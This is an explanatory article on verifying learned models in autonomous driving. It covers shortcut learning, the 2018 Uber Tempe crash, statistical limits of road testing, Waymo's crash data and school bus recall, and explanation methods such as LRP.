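# Verifying the behaviour of machine learning in safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving

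## What is being verified, and why a high test score is not enough

In engineering, verification means gathering evidence that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long done this for hand-written software. It is harder for a learned model, a program whose behaviour they fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules. This matters most in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can injure or kill someone. These include reading medical scans, parts of aviation and, above all, driving, since several companies already run driverless cars on public roads.

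### Written rules and fitted behaviour

Hand-written software for emergency braking might contain a rule that applies the brakes when the distance to the object ahead, divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.5 seconds. An inspector can find that rule in the code, ask why the threshold is 1.5 seconds and not 2, and work out every case in which the rule applies.

A learned model has no such line. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between, which turns the numbers of a camera image into an output such as "pedestrian, 93%" or a steering angle. The multipliers, called weights, run into the millions or billions, and no person chose them. During training, a procedure runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats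 this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its right answer, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output, and $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is. The expression doesn't take into account why an answer is right, so the network can rely on any feature of the images that lowers the average, sensible or not. An engineer can print out all the weights and still not know at what distance the car brakes for a child.

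### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, which splits the task into a chain of modules. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking commands. Engineers used to write much of this by hand, using learned models for particular jobs, and they could debug or replace one module without changing the rest.

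*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end if developers optimise it as one learned whole, from driving inputs to an action or a planned path. Many such systems still compute maps and object lists along the way. The best-known switch to this approach came in 2024, when Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, this version replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ code with a single neural network that runs from camera input to the car's controls.

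At the leading companies, machine learning now extends at least as far as planning the car's path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned components in the company's robotaxi software. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A "world decoder" takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate layer then checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based" too, though the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law. A verifier therefore cannot treat it as ordinary, readable code. In a related arrangement at Nvidia, a classical system and a learned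 reasoning system each propose a path, and an arbitration layer picks one. Nvidia's product director Matt Cragun presented this arrangement in September 2026 at a Japanese industry summit covered in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands, and quotes Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai as saying that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has an obvious interest in a standard that its rivals might not meet. The gap may also be narrower than either side claims. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its components jointly,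 with error signals flowing back through all of them.

A driving system is easier to verify when engineers can inspect intermediate outputs for which the right answer is known. If a module lists the objects in a scene, for example, an engineer can compare the list with the scene. If the system outputs only a path, it is hard to tell from a near miss with a cyclist whether the system overlooked her or misjudged her speed. However, Guan and colleagues note that the scores developers use to tune perception are only weakly related to the quality of the resulting driving, so modules that pass their separate tests may still drive badly together.

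### Requirements and the roads they apply to

A requirement must be specific enough that evidence could show the system doesn't meet it. A tester can check "The car stops for a person standing in its lane, at any speed up to 50 km/h, by day and under street lighting", but not "The car is safe around pedestrians". Verification means checking whether the system meets the requirement as written, while validation means checking whether meeting it would give people what they need on the road. A system can easily pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its requirements cover pedestrians only on crossings and it is deadly to anyone who crosses elsewhere.

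Requirements apply within an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which developers designed the system. A regulator can narrow that domain. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, six days after three of them drove into a construction closure on US 101. The cars continued to carry passengers on surface streets. For the ban to be lifted, Waymo must give the department enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, a requirement close to the textbook meaning of verification.

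### A detector that looks for stripes

The most common evidence about a learned model is its score on a test set, which consists of examples that developers hold back from training. The following invented example shows how that score can mislead.

A company developing a pedestrian detector sends a camera car through a city centre and collects 10,000 images, half with a pedestrian in view and half without. Because most of the pedestrians were filmed at crossings, 95% of the pedestrian images also show painted crossing stripes, compared with only 5% of the others. The company picks 8,000 images at random for training and keeps the other 2,000 for testing. Suppose training produces a detector that reports a pedestrian whenever an image contains stripes, whether or not a person is there.

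| Image shows | Share of test set | Detector's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and stripes | 47.5% | all right |
| Pedestrian, no stripes | 2.5% | all wrong |
| Stripes, no pedestrian | 2.5% | all wrong |
| Neither | 47.5% | all right |

The stripe detector scores 95% on the test. A detector that actually recognised people but was wrong on one image in twenty would get the same score. On a suburban road where six in ten pedestrians cross away from any marking, the stripe detector would miss those six. Collecting a hundred times as many test images on the same city-centre route would not expose the fault, because the larger sample would only measure the 95% more precisely.

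Overall accuracy is a weighted average, $\sum_g p_g a_g$, where $a_g$ is the accuracy on group $g$ (one row of the table) and $p_g$ is that group's share of the images. These shares differ between the test set and the road, so overall accuracy can differ too, even if every $a_g$ stays the same. The detector's worst-group accuracy, its accuracy on the row where it does worst, was zero in both cases.

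The stripes are a confounder, a feature that occurs with the right answer in the data but does not make it right. A model's reliance on a confounder is called a shortcut, or Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. About 200 pedestrians in the training data here have no stripes, but such exceptions often fail to correct a detector. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain why in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Networks tend to learn features that are easy to fit, and stripes are easier than people in all their postures and clothes. A network can memorise the few exceptions and keep using the shortcut for everything else. They add that validation and test images often contain the same coincidences as the training images, so the score stays high until deployment.

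Unlike in this example, real detectors usually rely on a shortcut only partly. A detector might use both the person and the stripes, and lose only some accuracy when the stripes are missing. The fault is then harder to notice in an average score, but just as serious for the people it affects.

The table would have revealed the problem quickly if someone had thought to label the stripes, but nobody knows beforehand which of the many features in a street scene to label. For this reason, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that an assessor has to examine the basis of a model's decisions as well as its test error. One of their cases was an image classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's source tag, which had gone unnoticed in a widely used dataset.

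An explanation here describes what in the input a decision depended on. A common form is the heatmap, an image that scores each pixel by its contribution to the decision. For the invented detector, the high scores would be on the road paint, not on the person. A single heatmap could be a fluke, so an auditor computes thousands and groups the inputs into clusters with similar explanations or features. A large cluster whose high scores were all on the tarmac would be hard to overlook, but a person would still have to recognise the pattern as crossing stripes and judge that stripes are not a valid basis for finding pedestrians.

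Planners can also get misleading scores. Developers often grade them by how closely the planned path follows the one a human driver took in a recording, which is called open-loop testing. The recorded traffic does not react to the planner, and the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes, because the recording continues as if the human were still driving. Guan and colleagues conclude that closeness to the recorded path is, by itself, limited evidence of safe driving. It often does not show whether the car would have avoided a collision.

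### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo XC90, with one operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), remains unusually detailed public evidence of how such a system fails.

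| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
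| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software mislabelled her and handled changes of label badly. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Without that history, it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road, so it assumed the usual goal for that kind of object: a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along the lane, and an unknown object would stay still. Pedestrians had a usual goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the system could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

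The resemblance to the stripe detector is limited. The assumption about crosswalks and the rule about discarding history were both part of the system's design, and an inspector could have found them by reading it. The unstable labels look more like a learned model's error, but a log of labels is not enough to establish whether the model relied on a shortcut. The NTSB connects the missing pedestrian label with the missing crosswalk in one passage, but in its analysis it says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

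Several failures did not involve a learned model. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a delay that Uber had built in for fear of false alarms then suppressed braking for one second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its braking avoided the collision in 17. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly.

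The operator had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television programme, according to phone records. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

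Much of this software did what its designers intended. The braking delay met its specification, so a check against the specification would have passed it, and catching the fault was a job for validation. The hazard was also familiar to Uber, which trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. The operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In the company's own simulation, the revised system braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

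A verifier works in roughly this order. They first look at measured behaviour on the road, such as the behaviour behind Waymo's recent school bus recall. They then turn to explanations of single decisions, which software groups into clusters for a person to read. If the explanations suggest that the model relies on a shortcut, the verifier tests this with an intervention, which changes one feature of the input and holds the rest fixed. Confirmed shortcuts are then repaired. The verifier uses proofs and simulation to address questions that the explanations leave open. Finally, they present the evidence to an assessor or regulator as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety standards help shape this argument.

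## What road testing can show, with Waymo's school bus recall as an example

To test on the road whether a car drives safely, verifiers measure how often it fails, as a share of its chances to fail. They can measure this rate for a whole fleet, such as injury crashes per million miles, or for a single situation, such as the share of stopped school buses that a car passes when it should have waited. Before the test begins, they have to define what counts as a failure and what counts as a chance to fail. For example, they must decide whether a car that stops for the bus and then creeps forward has failed, and whether a bus on the far side of a wide road counts as an encounter.

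### How much a clean record proves

A car that waits correctly at all $n$ stopped school buses it meets may still have a failure rate $p$ above zero, because a car that rarely fails will often pass a short test. If the encounters are independent trials, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. A car with a failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 encounters without a failure, so 100 such encounters are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

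The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 300 encounters without a failure, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. This means that if the failure rate were 1% or more, at most one test of this length in twenty would have no failures. It does not mean that the car's failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would then need about 475 encounters in total to bring the limit back to 1%.

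The same formula works for miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied it to road deaths. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$ miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

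Waymo alone has now driven almost that far without a human driver, but this does not complete RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small to detect a difference from human drivers. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while most of Waymo's driving has been on city streets.

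The bound depends on other assumptions that driving can easily break. The encounters must be independent, but 300 encounters with the same bus at the same stop are not, and a tester would learn little from them about other stops. Situations must also occur in the test in the same proportions as on the road. If a car reached the bus from a side street in six of the 300 encounters, the upper limit on the failure rate for side streets alone is 39%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the shortcut $3/n$ is inaccurate with so few trials.) Testers must also notice and record every failure, because any they miss count as successes.

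Assuming that the software stays the same causes the most trouble for learned models. Retraining can change behaviour in situations that developers didn't mean to affect, so strictly speaking each release needs its own road testing. Developers reuse evidence from older releases by arguing that the new one is similar enough, but they also need evidence for that similarity.

Developers also can't collect all the miles before they carry passengers. They start with a few cars, add more if the record is good, and repeat. Safety researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reviews work by Bishop and colleagues, who consider the practice inevitable. They propose a statistical method for limiting the risk as deployment grows, because the early safety claims have a real chance of being wrong.

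### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
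| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The 95% reduction in the top row is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three, compared with about 58 at the human rate over the same distance. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. For injuries of any severity, the count is about 183 against an expected 1,024, which gives a narrower interval of about 79% to 85%. Both calculations treat the human rate as exact. Random error in that rate is small because it comes from billions of miles, but the intervals don't cover errors in how Waymo constructed the comparison.

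Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles there. The zero-failure bound for that distance is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a one in seven chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

For the human baseline, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. Human drivers don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with injuries of any severity. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious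 crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a critic could reasonably ask for a comparison with sober, attentive ones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which examined insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021.

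Waymo's comparison with human drivers cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. The cities where Waymo operates also have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). Waymo also calculates these results itself, although it publishes the underlying data and outsiders can repeat the work.

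These objections are unlikely to explain a difference this large in injury crashes on city streets, but they limit what else a verifier can conclude from it. In particular, Waymo pools data from every software release since it began driving without a person at the wheel, so the average doesn't show how safe the current release is.

The average also combines very different results for different kinds of crash. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where it expected 404 at the human rate, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, where it expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and people, points out that a type of crash shrinks as a share of the total only if its rate falls by a larger percentage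 than the total rate. Rear-end crashes can therefore make up a larger share even when there are fewer of them per mile, as happened here.

### The school bus recall

These crash rates don't include cases where a car drives past a school bus without hitting anyone. American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or the folding stop sign on its side (the stop arm) is extended, because children may be crossing the road.

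On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that the fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

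Waymo's engineers were investigating a rise in such incidents that same month. The company later reported their findings in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path.

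This case shows why a verifier cannot assume that miles driven on old software are evidence that new software is safe. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, but the company says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so those miles could not have revealed it.

On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction before its next regular update. It installed the new software on the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November, lawyers for Austin's public school district wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove on. Five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo assured the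 district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. The district took this as proof that the updates weren't working. But some of the cars involved may not have had the new software yet, since Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It formally filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall in the United States is a legal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, and it doesn't always require a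 garage visit. Every affected Waymo car had received the new software more than three weeks before the company filed. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

The incidents continued, and in mid-January 2026 the Austin district put its total at 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a company's remedy was adequate and can lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports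 that the agency is also looking for the causes of these later incidents.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. But citations count only the failures that a police officer or a camera catches. The first incident that Waymo itself traced to the defect, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Cars also meet fewer school buses while schools are closed for the summer.

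### The person who answered "No"

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later incidents, which involved a mistake by a person.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The software then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who give the cars information or advice: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, one of them following the Waymo car.

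The software had behaved correctly up to the point when it sent its question to the agent. A test of the software alone might therefore have counted this encounter as a success if the test ended when the car stopped, or if it supplied the right answer in place of the agent's. A requirement that the car wait for school buses has to cover everything that can make the car move, including the wording of the question, the video the agent sees, and how far the software relies on the reply. NHTSA took this view in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter it sent to Waymo a month before the January incident. The agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle", and asked what criteria the software or the remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed.

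The NTSB has not established why the agent gave the wrong answer. Its preliminary report leaves open whether the video was unclear, whether the agent misread it, and whether the software could have overruled a reply that contradicted its sensors. The report also doesn't give the number of other incidents that involved remote staff.

### Did the repair work?

Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified came after the repair, but this doesn't prove that the repair failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before 17 November 2025, whereas the period after that date had lasted almost a year when the agency opened its query. Even if the repair had cut the failure rate by two thirds, most of the incidents could still have come after it. Calculating the rate requires knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses in each period. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA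 asked Waymo for the number of encounters for every vehicle. The agency has also kept its total count of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

Austin's figures allow a rough check of whether the repair helped. The district counted five more violations between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school once Thanksgiving and the winter holidays are excluded. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected seven or eight violations, but would have seen five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance alone. The numbers are therefore too small to show whether the repair helped.

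Even without a repair, Austin would have had a week without violations about 22% of the time. Under the zero-failure bound, two consecutive school weeks without violations would have been needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 20 to show that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level. Waymo began installing the correction six days after deciding to do so. Its filing mentions "successful validation" beforehand but doesn't describe it. Simulation can produce large numbers of encounters much faster than road testing, but they must resemble real ones closely enough to be useful evidence.

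The standard the repair has to meet also matters. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the January incident suggests that human driving is a low standard. A fleet could outperform human drivers and still break the law regularly. The Austin district was asking for a stricter standard, a guarantee that the cars would comply.

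A good overall crash record cannot show whether the cars handle a particular situation safely. If one of these incidents had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen from about three to four, and the reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 93%, even though the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake. A verifier has to count failures in each important situation separately, and count them again after each repair.

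Closed freeway lanes have caused Waymo similar trouble. In an earlier 2026 recall (26E035), NHTSA described software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed a remedy. In November, soon after the US 101 incident that led California to bar its cars from freeways, Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis over 11 entries into closed freeway lanes (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). It had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it is not evidence about this problem.

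### What caused the school bus failures?

Waymo traces the original defect to a change in how its software predicted the intentions of other road users. The company has elsewhere described a learned component for such predictions, so the change may well have involved a newly trained model. The recall filing does not establish whether it did, and at least three faults would fit its account.

The new predictions may simply have been wrong, for instance if the software predicted that a bus still loading children was about to pull away. If a learned model made the predictions, that would point to an error in the model, and perhaps to a shortcut. Or the predictions may have been no worse than before, but engineers had tuned the test for whether the car was blocking a priority vehicle to the old predictions, and it now gave too many false alarms. Or the software may always have ranked clearing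 the way above waiting for a school bus, which did no harm until the new predictions made the two conflict.

Waymo says the corrected software no longer prioritizes getting out of a vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus. This sounds most like a fix for a wrong ranking of priorities. However, engineers can also change a ranking to limit the effects of a bad prediction, which would then remain in the software and might cause trouble elsewhere. The incidents after the remedy could come from such a remaining fault, from errors by remote staff like the one in January, or from something unrelated.

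Counting incidents can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each of them results in a car driving past a bus. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA therefore also asked for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and the movements it predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the software's decision. These records could show that the software predicted the bus would move. If a learned model made that prediction, an investigator would still have to find out what in the scene the prediction depended on.

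## Computing explanations of a model's decisions and checking them

An auditor computes an explanation from the model to find out whether a prediction about a school bus depended on its wheels, its lights or a gap in the traffic behind it. Several methods do this, and two of them can give different results for the same image without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

A network small enough to work by hand shows the differences. It sees three pixels, a, b and c, with brightness 3, 1 and 3. Its first hidden unit adds a and b, and its second adds b and c, so both have the value 4. The output is 1.5 times the first unit plus the second:

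$$f = 1.5\,(a+b) + (b+c) = 6 + 4 = 10$$

Suppose the car brakes whenever the output is at least 8.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | LRP score | Part through unit 1 | Part through unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

### Which small change would matter

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Brightening b by 0.1 raises the output by 0.25, more than the same change to a or c, because b feeds both hidden units. The gradient therefore ranks b first. Most of the 10 came from the two brighter pixels, but the gradient doesn't show this.

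In deep networks the gradient is also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, ran an image classifier called VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself, and a heatmap drawn from it would inherit that noise. A method called SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradient along a path from a reference image $\tilde{x}$, often a black one, to the real image $x$:

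$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \big[\nabla f(\tilde{x} + t(x-\tilde{x}))\big]_i\, dt$$

These scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images, so they measure contributions and not just sensitivity. However, they depend on the reference image. With a black reference image, a black pixel always scores zero, even if the model relies on dark clothing.

Occlusion is a simpler method, in which the auditor covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. It does not require access to the weights, so it may be the only option for an outside assessor who can only send images to a supplier's model and read its outputs. The resulting heatmaps are coarse and slow to compute. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 2.4 occlusion heatmaps per second, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 204 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

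### How LRP divides the score

LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides the score it receives among the units below it, in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of lower unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to upper unit $k$, and $R_k$ is the score that unit $k$ passes on.

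In the small network, the first hidden unit contributes 6 to the output of 10 and the second contributes 4, so these are their scores. Pixels a and b contribute to the first unit's value in the ratio 3:1, so a receives 4.5 of its score and b receives 1.5. Pixels b and c contribute to the second unit's value in the ratio 1:3, so b receives 1 and c receives 3. Pixel b therefore receives 2.5 in total, and the three pixels together receive 4.5 + 2.5 + 3 = 10.

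The total stays the same because the fractions that each upper unit hands out add up to 1. Summing the rule over all lower units gives

$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$$

at every layer, so the heatmap as a whole adds up to the output. This is the conservation property. It fails if units have biases, which are constants that a network adds to their sums. If pixel a had brightness 2 and the first unit had a bias of 1, the output would still be 10, but 1.5 of it would go to the bias and the pixels would share only 8.5.

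Conservation doesn't prove that a heatmap is right. Splitting the score of 10 equally among the three pixels would also conserve it, but would be useless as an explanation.

Negative contributions can make the scores much larger than the value they explain. A unit that receives +5 from one input and −4 from another has a value of only 1, but the basic rule splits a score of 1 into +5 and −4. Over many layers, these large opposing scores make heatmaps hard to read. Samek and colleagues therefore recommend, for the lower layers, a variant that replaces each weight $w_{jk}$ in the rule with $w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+$, where $w_{jk}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores in this example shrink to about +1.67 and −0.67. The heatmap is easier to read, but an auditor who reports it should also report the rule and the value of $\gamma$, since a different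 $\gamma$ gives a different heatmap for the same decision.

LRP needs access to the network's layers and a rule for each type of layer, but computing an explanation takes only about three times as long as running the network once. This makes it practical to compute the thousands of heatmaps needed for clustering.

### Channels and counterfactual images

A heatmap shows where the evidence was, but often not what the model recognised there. If the high scores lie around a pedestrian's feet on a crossing, the detector may have used the legs or the painted stripes. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, can help distinguish these cases. It runs the LRP calculation but keeps only the score that passes through a chosen internal channel, a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The last two columns of the table show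 this calculation for the small network, treating each hidden unit as a channel. In the detector, one channel might carry the score for upright limbs and another the score for pale stripes. The auditor still has to work out what each channel responds to, usually by looking at the images in which it carried the highest score.

A counterfactual image shows the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. In the small network, the output has to fall by more than 2 before the car stops braking. Dimming b by slightly more than 0.8 is enough, while a would have to change by more than 1.33 and c by more than 2. The counterfactual therefore changes b, although LRP gives b the lowest score of the three.

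For real images, the smallest change is often useless to a person. Samek and colleagues show that an alteration nobody would notice can change a network's output dramatically. Programs that make counterfactuals therefore restrict the search to realistic images, usually with a second learned model that generates them. This makes the result depend on the second model as well. If it has rarely seen a city junction without crossing stripes, it may fail to draw one, and the auditor would never learn that removing the stripes flips the decision. (Developers also use counterfactual images as training data to repair shortcuts.)

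### Concepts inside an end-to-end planner

Driving decisions usually depend on several things at once, such as a traffic light, a car ahead and the edge of the road. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, argue that heatmaps explain such decisions poorly because each highlights only the most prominent factor. They instead looked for concepts inside end-to-end planners that score many candidate paths on criteria such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights.

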